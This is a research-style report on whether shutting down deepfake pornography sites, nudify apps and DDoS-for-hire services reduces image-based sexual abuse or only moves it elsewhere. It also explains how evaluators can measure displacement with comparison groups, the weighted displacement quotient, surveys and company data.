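Reddit banned its deepfake forum in February 2018, and a replacement, MrDeepFakes, opened eight days later with a discussion forum and a collection of videos (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023, *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*). From January 2020 to August 2021, the new forum averaged about 725 posts a month, or 9.5 per cent of the Reddit forum's total in its busiest month.

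Most of the Reddit forum's activity therefore did not reappear in the forum that replaced it. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because Reddit's busiest month came just after the first wave of news stories, and some users would have left anyway. It also leaves out the videos that were the site's main business. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites research that found 43,000 sexual deepfake videos there in November 2023, depicting 3,800 people and viewed more than 1.5 billion times. The ban seems to have reduced the number of people who discussed making deepfakes, but it did not prevent a specialist site from attracting a huge audience, and nobody knows how large that audience would have been on Reddit.

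Newcomers could still find the community. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 YouTube video tutorials and found that more than half linked to face-swapping software whose download pages sent users to MrDeepFakes for help. Removing those links in 2018 might have limited the site's growth as much as the ban did. Some members said they had nowhere else to learn, so the bans also made them more dependent on a site that existed to host abusive videos.

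Studies of other banned communities suggest that mainly a committed minority moves to new sites. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) tracked Reddit users who moved to Voat, a rival site. The bans reduced the communities' size and activity overall, but a small group of dedicated migrants played a large part in building the new conspiracy forum. Conspiracy users who left Reddit completely were also more active and more toxic on Voat than migrants from other banned communities. A ban can thus reduce the number of participants but leave those who remain among more toxic users.

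Leaders also make a move easier. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) describes a banned Reddit forum for "incels", men who resent being without a sexual partner. Before the ban, a core member had talked to the forum's moderators about leaving Reddit. He set up a separate website, and the members organised the migration in chat channels. A community may also retreat to its own backup without joining a rival. Kiwi Farms users did so on Telegram, and *No Easy Way Out* found no sign that they had moved to a similar forum.

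### Where MrDeepFakes users went

MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. No published study seems to have followed its members individually. In the closest study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured activity on 4chan's board for sexual requests and on two other sites that they do not name, all of which host sexual deepfakes.

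They needed to estimate how much activity there would have been without the vote and the closure. For each deepfake section, they built a comparison from the same site's ordinary pornography sections, weighted so that the mixture matched the deepfake section's activity before 28 April, the date of the vote. The effect in week *t* is then:

gap(*t*) = actual posts(*t*) − weighted mixture of the other sections' posts(*t*)

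The study repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the affected one, then ranked the sections by how much their gap grew afterwards. Any given section would rank first of 27 by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The study covers the 23 weeks to the end of September 2025.

| Section | Average gap in posts a week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| First site, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
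| Second site, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Second site, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Second site, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity around without reducing it. They did find that posting on these sites did not fall in the months after the closure, apart from a possible dip in one section. In a sample of 1,000 thread-opening posts on the 4chan board, 86 per cent asked for AI-made sexual images, mostly of private people such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

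The rise is weaker evidence of displacement, because it looks too large to consist mainly of former MrDeepFakes posters. The first site gained about 111 more newly active posters a week than expected, or about 2,560 over the 23 weeks. Only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes, according to the count that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use. The 2,560 may include some people twice, since anyone who posted after two months of silence counted as newly active. Even so, many of them must have been former viewers who began to post, people from elsewhere, or people new to the abuse.

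Better image generators could also have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in most of the ordinary pornography sections, and the method would count that growth as an effect of the closure. On the first site the gap opened in mid-March, before the vote and in the same month as an enforcement deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so some of the later posts there may have been delayed by the outage. The timing fits displacement better on 4chan than on the second site, where posts in the "AI-generated" section dipped until mid-June and then rose sharply.

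The study also has no figures for the activity that disappeared with MrDeepFakes. It would miss people who only watched videos there and then stopped, as well as people who moved to private groups. It is unknown whether the total audience for sexual deepfakes fell.

Researchers whose work Novaknown summarised found 38 sites devoted to such images in February and March 2026, nine months after MrDeepFakes closed. Without a similar count from before the closure, nobody can tell whether those sites replaced it or already existed alongside it. The same gap affects the more recent seizures. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) covers one in June. In September the Manhattan district attorney seized the addresses of 12 more sites, which had depicted more than 1,200 people (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*).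 There seems to be no published data on where the visitors to any of these sites went.

### What takedowns did to attacks for hire

The best measurements of displacement online come from studies of booters, services that knock websites offline. Booters resemble nudify tools in some ways, since both sell something harmful for a few dollars to customers with little skill, many of them probably young. Booters are easier to study because their attacks leave records that researchers can count.

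In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, measured traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One of the booters was soon operating from a new address.

The police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had four independent sets of attack records and also ran the page that visitors to the seized addresses saw. They found large effects on the businesses and a much smaller one on the attacks:

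- Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 never returned.
- The booters that came back under new addresses had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before.
- Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but only for about six weeks.
- A second round of 13 seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on attacks, and all 11 booters involved returned.

A fall of 30 per cent for six weeks removes about 3.5 per cent of a year's attacks (0.30 × 6 ÷ 52). Even this may be an overestimate, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The largest booters did not absorb the seized booters' customers after the first round of seizures. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to new, smaller services, which suggests that demand persisted and other sellers met it.

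The lesson for nudify sites is that seizing an address can ruin one operator without reducing the abuse for long. The loss of visitors supports the view that a site's address is hard to replace, but attacks recovered even though 23 operators left the business. Operators also adapted by registering a smaller share of their addresses in the United States, which accounted for 88 per cent of the first addresses seized and 69 per cent of those seized five months later.

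Warning adverts had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while those on other countries rose, though the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. The adverts reached people searching for any booter, whereas a seizure affects only one service's customers. This supports putting warnings on searches for nudify tools, provided that search engines keep showing them.

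Evidence on other markets is thinner. When police seized AlphaBay, a large darknet market, in 2017, many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. Knowing where people will go can therefore help investigators. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on the 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking, after which two big sites for sex adverts closed. Within months, adverts and visits to offshore sites had increased significantly. Large illegal or disputed markets can therefore rebuild, but we cannot tell from these cases how many individual customers gave up.

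### Who moves and who stops

Reviews of research on ordinary crime suggest that whether offenders move elsewhere depends on their motives, what else they know how to do, and which opportunities are close at hand. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, and 43 per cent said they would look for another target if something stopped them. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had been doing it because it was an easy way to earn money, and they stopped when it became difficult.

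On this evidence, the skilled makers on 4chan are the most likely to continue. They enjoy their standing among other members, have the software on their own computers, and often know several forums. Closing one forum might interrupt them for only a few days. They can also save their materials, as users did when Civitai banned models of real people. Losing their audience might affect them more than losing their tools, though they can find a new one fairly easily.

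Most commercial operators will also try to continue, because they want the money. But those who return may not recover their customers, and about half of the booters in the first round of seizures gave up. A nudify operator might give up too if his new address attracts only a tenth of his old visitors and he is paying for servers and affiliates.

Extortionists are the offenders most likely to change method. Among reports of sexual extortion of minors in which the tactics could be identified, 11 per cent involved fabricated images, according to figures cited in Ó Ciardha and colleagues' paper on AI-generated child abuse imagery. Most extortionists evidently have other methods, such as persuading the victim to send a real picture. Blocking image generators will therefore probably reduce the number of fakes more than the amount of extortion.

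Impulsive offenders should be easier to stop. Many of the New Zealand offenders acted straight after a break-up, and a refusal or a delay of a few hours could give their anger time to pass. It could also lead an offender to make threats instead, or to use a real picture if he has one. Most of the offenders Flynn et al. interviewed evidently had real pictures. No study has measured how often offenders blocked from one form of image abuse switch to another.

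Pupils who depend on an app are probably the most likely to stop, and the booter records offer some indirect support for this. Of about 653,000 internet addresses that visited the seized booters, 75 per cent went to only one of them. Many of those visitors may have known no other service, though Vu and colleagues could not see visits to booters that the police had not seized. Most customers also did not take the precautions that would make them hard to deter. Only about 2 per cent of sessions used a public tool for hiding the visitor's location, and none used Tor, the software that gives access to much of the darknet.

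However, nudify tools are easier to find than booters are now. After 25 removal requests from the National Crime Agency, booters had almost disappeared from Google's results, whereas nudify tools had not. If one app disappears and another is the top result, even a lazy user will switch. Closing one app therefore cannot show whether pupils would give up if all nudify tools became hard to find.

A closure can also reduce the number of offenders much more than the number of images. In an invented example, 10 committed makers produce ten images a month each and 90 casual users produce one each, 190 in total. If the makers all move and the casual users all stop, the number of offenders falls by 90 per cent but the number of images by only 47 per cent. Harm to private people could fall by more than 47 per cent, because casual users more often target someone they know and show the picture to people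 who know her.

Criminologists call displacement benign if the new offence does less harm than the old one, and malign if it does more. After a site closes, a man who used to post fakes there might make them only for himself. He still violates the woman's consent, but fewer people will see the pictures and she may never have to face them at work. If he instead joins a forum whose members teach him, and anyone else who asks, to make fakes, the closure has made him more dangerous. Both outcomes are plausible, and counting visits to the closed site would not show which had occurred.

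### Whether synthetic child abuse imagery replaces real abuse

Some people hope for displacement in the case of images of children. They argue that a man with a sexual interest in children might use AI images instead of photographs of real abuse, or instead of abusing a child. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri explored a version of this argument in 2018, before the current image generators existed. They suggested that material made without any real child may not be harmful in itself and might prevent some offences. Some population studies have also found lower rates of sexual offending, including child abuse, where pornography became easier to get.

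Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the substitution argument for the images people now make. Many of these images involve real children, because offenders alter ordinary photographs of children and create new images of known abuse victims. Some widely used models were also trained on datasets that included abuse images. A developer might build a model that is trained without abuse images and depicts no real child, but offenders can already download models without those limits.

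They also object that the comparison with drug treatment fails. A clinic can give an addict a measured dose under supervision, but a man with an image generator can make as many pictures as he likes, as violent as he likes, unsupervised. He may also join forums whose members tell him that the images are harmless. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in 2024 that some forum users had discussed showing AI images to people who had not offended as a "gateway" to images of real abuse.

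The danger may be greatest for people held back so far by fear or conscience. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think a substitute that seems safe and legal could weaken that restraint. They cite a British survey in which 40 per cent of adults thought AI-generated child abuse material was legal or were unsure. The substitution argument also depends on users being adults who are managing a lasting sexual interest, so it does not apply to a boy who makes a sexual image of a girl in his class out of curiosity or to impress his friends.

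The evidence that AI images lead to worse offences is indirect. In a 2022 study by Tegan Insoll and colleagues, people who used abuse material more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. The material may encourage contact, or the people most inclined to abuse children may also use the most material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that there is little evidence linking offenders' harm-minimising beliefs to offending. The population studies are no stronger, because many other things changed in the same countries over the same years. No study has compared contact offences among people who use AI images and similar people who don't.

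The substitution claim and the claim that every closure merely moves offenders both treat the amount of offending as roughly fixed, so that an easier outlet replaces a harder one and a blocked outlet sends people to the next. The displacement reviews count against that assumption for most crime. It is more plausible for offending driven by a lasting sexual interest than for shoplifting, but even here an easy new opportunity can draw in people who would otherwise not have offended. Because the harm to identifiable children is certain and the benefit is a guess, defenders of substitution should have to produce the evidence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues allow for the narrow possibility that carefully controlled synthetic material, made without any real child's likeness, might help some people avoid offending, but they would want strict ethical scrutiny and strong evidence before anyone tried it.

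## How to measure whether a measure worked

Researchers usually begin studying a closure after it has happened, when it is too late to record what came before. A company or regulator planning a measure knows the date in advance, so it can record conditions beforehand.

### Planning the evaluation

Suppose a social network plans to make its AI image editor refuse to undress real people, starting in one country. The evaluator first names the step of the crime script that the measure should change, here generating the image. Refusals do not remove existing images, so a study that counted every sexual fake on the network could miss a real effect.

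An evaluator chooses an outcome to measure, preferably one close to the harm, such as the number of sexual images of real people or the number of people shown in them. These measures can differ, since ten fakes of one woman and one fake each of ten women are both ten images but show different numbers of people.

Next, the evaluator works out where displaced abuse would appear. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Your Local Displacement Potential* suggests asking what offenders get from the offence, whether they know other places to commit it, and whether they have the skills to do something else. Some users will make the picture with another tool and post it on the same network, as Grok's users could, so she should also count uploaded fakes that were made elsewhere. To detect users who keep their pictures to themselves, she would need traffic figures for nudify sites,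 or a survey.

Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, had to decide where to look for displaced crime when they evaluated a seven-week police operation in Camden, New Jersey. They asked officers how far a displaced offender would go, and took account of barriers such as a river, a park and gang territories. An evaluator of an online measure could read the threads in which users recommend tools to each other to see where displaced users might go. The search needs to be wide enough to catch displacement, but not so wide that unrelated changes hide it.

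The comparison should be subject to the same trends as the target but not to the measure. If the comparison is a rival chatbot, blocked users may move to it, which would raise its figures and make the measure look more successful than it was. The same network in a country where the image editor has not changed is a safer comparison, although some users will disguise their location.

The evaluator should publish her dates, definitions and calculations before she sees any results, because it is easy to pick a period afterwards that makes the measure look effective. In Grok's case, a baseline taken from the first days of January would show a huge fall whatever X had done. A baseline of several months avoids this. X should also tell her when it switched the refusals on, which may not be the day it announced them.

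Finally, she decides how long to follow the figures. In Camden, violent crime in the targeted area rose 7.7 per cent during the operation, but in the seven weeks afterwards it was 23.1 per cent below its starting level. The booter seizures had the opposite pattern, with an immediate fall that lasted about six weeks. Following the figures for a year and reporting at one, six and twelve months would show both patterns.

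### What each outcome misses

| Outcome | What it mainly measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Apps removed | A store's enforcement | The apps that remain, and whether anyone used them |
| Downloads | New users of an app | People who already have it; harmless uses also count |
| Site visits | Interest in a known list of sites | Unlisted sites, and models that people run at home |
| Models hosted | How easily people can get a tool | Private copies, and how often people use them |
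| Requests posted | Public demand | Private requests, and whether the tool complied |
| Helpline and hotline reports | Abuse that someone noticed and reported | Victims who tell nobody or never find out |
| Victimisation surveys | People who know that somebody targeted them | Victims who never find out, and small changes |

Companies most like to publish counts of removals, but these are the least useful figures for measuring abuse. In an invented example, a store has 100 nudify apps one year and removes 50, then has 20 the next year and removes 15. Removals have fallen by 70 per cent, which looks like weaker enforcement, but the number of apps left has fallen from 50 to five. Repeating the same searches and tests on fixed dates would show the improvement, though it would measure how easily people can find a tool, not how often they misuse one.

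Reports have a similar weakness, because they depend on how hard people look. Recorded drug crime in Camden's target area rose 81 per cent during the police operation, mainly because officers were there to detect it. Reports to NCMEC can rise when an American platform starts scanning for abuse images, and calls to the Revenge Porn Helpline can rise after a publicity campaign. Burton and colleagues found that reports of sexual extortion grew by 1,332 per cent and reports of child sexual exploitation by 2,206 per cent in the first five years of Australia's eSafety scheme, but the scheme was new and people were still learning that it existed.

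Most victims may never appear in figures based on reports. In Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 62 per cent of teenagers who had not been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34 per cent of victims had told one. Reports are more useful for spotting a new kind of abuse early. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said the images were faked or manipulated.

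### What the latest surveys found

Surveys can reach victims who told nobody. RMIT University in Melbourne led a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7 per cent had experienced this abuse since turning 18, meaning that someone had made or shared AI intimate images of them without consent or threatened to release them.

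The rate was 10.2 per cent among men and 3.8 per cent among women. This is surprising, because women appear in nearly all the likeness models that researchers have examined and in most of Grok's images. Sexual extortion, which often targets men, may explain part of the difference. Women may also be less likely to find out about the fakes if the man who made them keeps them to himself or shares them in a private group. Because the survey asks about something rare, a few per cent of people carelessly ticking the wrong box could produce much of the result.

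Women in the RMIT survey reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed over 16,000 adults in ten countries about image-based abuse of every kind, real or AI-made. They found that 22.6 per cent had experienced it, with similar rates for men and women, but women again reported greater harm. An evaluator who recorded only whether people had been victims would miss this difference in harm.

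Surveying offenders is also worthwhile, because they know about images that their victims have never seen. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of over 7,000 people in the same three countries, in which 3.2 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Some offenders presumably did not admit it.

Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) found that 4 per cent of 657 American teenagers knew of a deepfake nude of themselves, and 2 per cent had made one of somebody else. A 2024 Thorn survey had put the first figure at 6 per cent. The fall is encouraging but could easily be chance, as 4 per cent of 657 is only about 26 people. Thorn also recruited from volunteer panels and required a parent's consent, which may have kept some victims out.

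By the same calculation as for the chatbot trial, each survey would need about 5,300 teenagers to reliably detect a fall from 4 to 3 per cent. That is eight times Thorn's sample. Surveys can therefore measure the effect of a national law or a change by every large company, but probably not the closure of one app.

*AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on an Australian politician's website, reports that at least one in 25 respondents had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. Thorn's figure of 4 per cent is also one in 25, but the two are not comparable because Thorn did not count friends.

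The Australian survey also found that AI was involved in 26 per cent of cases in which somebody shared sexual images without consent. Asking about AI involvement again would help detect one kind of displacement. If AI's share fell after a measure but the total number of victims did not, offenders would probably have gone back to using real pictures.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Once the figures are in, the evaluator has to compare the fall in one place with any rise in another. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, developed a formula for doing this with burglary, called the weighted displacement quotient:

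quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the amount of abuse in the targeted channel, B is the amount in the channel it might move to, and C is the amount in the comparison. 0 means before the measure and 1 means after. Dividing by C removes any trend that affected all three.

In the invented example, the editor made 1,000 sexual images of real people a week in the trial country before the refusals and 400 a week afterwards. Over the same period, users there went from uploading 500 fakes a week made with other tools to uploading 650. In the comparison country, the editor made 1,000 a week throughout.

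(650/1,000 − 500/1,000) ÷ (400/1,000 − 1,000/1,000) = 0.15 ÷ −0.60 = −0.25

The editor made 600 fewer images a week, but users uploaded 150 more. Displacement therefore offset a quarter of the reduction, leaving a net drop of 450 images a week.

At −1 the rise cancels the fall, and below −1 the measure has made things worse. If uploads had risen to 1,200, the quotient would be −1.17 and there would be 100 more images a week than before. A value above 0 means diffusion of benefits. If uploads had fallen to 350, the quotient would be +0.25. Above +1, abuse has fallen more in the other channel than in the targeted one.

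These readings are valid only if abuse in the targeted channel fell relative to the comparison, and Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a measure only in that case. Otherwise the formula can give misleading results. In Camden, violent crime rose at almost the same rate in the target area as in the rest of the city, so the denominator was close to zero. The quotient came out at −108.5, which would normally indicate severe displacement, even though violent crime in the surrounding area had fallen by more than half.

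Ratcliffe and Breen made a less obvious mistake with vehicle crime there. It fell by 5.3 per cent in the target area and 2.4 per cent around it, but by 43.6 per cent in the rest of the city. The numerator and denominator of the formula were both positive, so the quotient was +2.3. They read this as diffusion of benefits, but the target area and the area around it had both done much worse than the rest of the city.

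The choice of comparison can also change the answer a great deal. The table keeps the same figures for the editor and the uploads and changes only what happened in the comparison country. The last column is the total net effect, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. It estimates how many images the measure prevented overall:

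total net effect = (A0 × C1/C0 − A1) + (B0 × C1/C0 − B1)

| Comparison country, after | Images prevented in the editor | Extra uploads | Quotient | Total net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 250 | −0.63 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 150 | −0.25 | 450 |
| 1,250 | 850 | 25 | −0.03 | 825 |

The measure had only a third of its apparent effect if people were losing interest anyway, as in the first row, and nearly twice its apparent effect if demand was growing, as in the last row.

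Evaluators should publish the crime counts alongside the weighted displacement quotient so that others can check the calculation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* works through a project in Lancashire, England, where crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 nearby, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The guide gives a quotient of 0.41, but the correct figure from its counts is 0.26. Its estimate that the project prevented about 131 crimes is correct.

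Neither formula comes with a margin of error. In *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, Wheeler (2020) uses a test he devised with Jerry Ratcliffe that subtracts the changes instead of dividing them, which makes a margin easy to calculate. He advises against using it when any count is below five. The test also treats offences as independent, but one person can make hundreds of images in an evening, so the true margin for image abuse would be wider than the calculated one. Counting the people who make the images would be safer than counting the images.

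### When displaced images do more or less harm

The calculation so far treats every image as equally harmful. If each displaced image did half as much harm as one from the editor, perhaps because fewer people saw it, the quotient would change from −0.25 to −0.125. If each did twice as much harm, the quotient would be −0.5, and at four times as much, displacement would cancel the whole gain.

Wheeler estimates the change in each type of crime separately, multiplies it by a weight for harm, and adds up the results. Analysts take the weights from criminal sentences, police costs or surveys of how serious people think each crime is. Image abuse has no agreed scale of harm. Criminal sentences would be a poor guide because countries punish the same picture differently, so it would be better to ask victims.

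An evaluator who cannot defend any particular weight can report the break-even point, which is 4 in this example. Readers can then judge whether a fake made elsewhere and uploaded is likely to do four times as much harm as one made with the network's own editor. That seems unlikely for most pictures, but it might be true if the refusals drove users to a forum that demands the victim's name.

### What companies would have to release

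Outsiders can count apps and public posts, but most of the other figures belong to companies. A proper study would need weekly totals by country:

- Developers of image tools would report how many requests they refused, how many images they made, and what they found when they checked a random sample.
- App stores would report downloads of each nudify app, including those they later removed.
- Search engines would report clicks on nudify tools and on the articles that recommend them.
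- Payment companies would report how much money the accounts they closed had been taking, and whether the same owners came back.
- Social networks would report how many fakes they removed and how many people had already seen them.

Each company would also have to give the date of every change to its rules and filters. Researchers would not need users' names or the images themselves. Company staff or a hotline would have to classify sexual images of children, because researchers generally cannot lawfully hold them.

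The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring this. Researchers approved by a national regulator can obtain data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study the risks that the law covers. The rule applies to the largest social networks and to Apple's and Google's app stores, but not to payment companies or web hosts, and even the most popular nudify sites are too small. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

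In Britain, Ofcom can demand information from the services it regulates. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets ministers give independent researchers access, but only by making further regulations. Australia's eSafety can order companies to explain what they are doing about child abuse material. Its third report on their answers covered the second half of 2025 and highlighted gaps in detecting abuse in live video, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published 3rd transparency report on child sexual exploitation* (2026). Such reports show which safeguards companies have, but an evaluator would still need counts from before and after each change.

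The United States has no general law of this kind, though companies sometimes cooperate voluntarily. For example, Google's trust and safety researchers are partners in RMIT's project, according to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*. But a company that volunteers data can stop. When state attorneys general and city attorneys settle a case, they could require the company to report figures regularly, which would give researchers data from the companies with the worst records.
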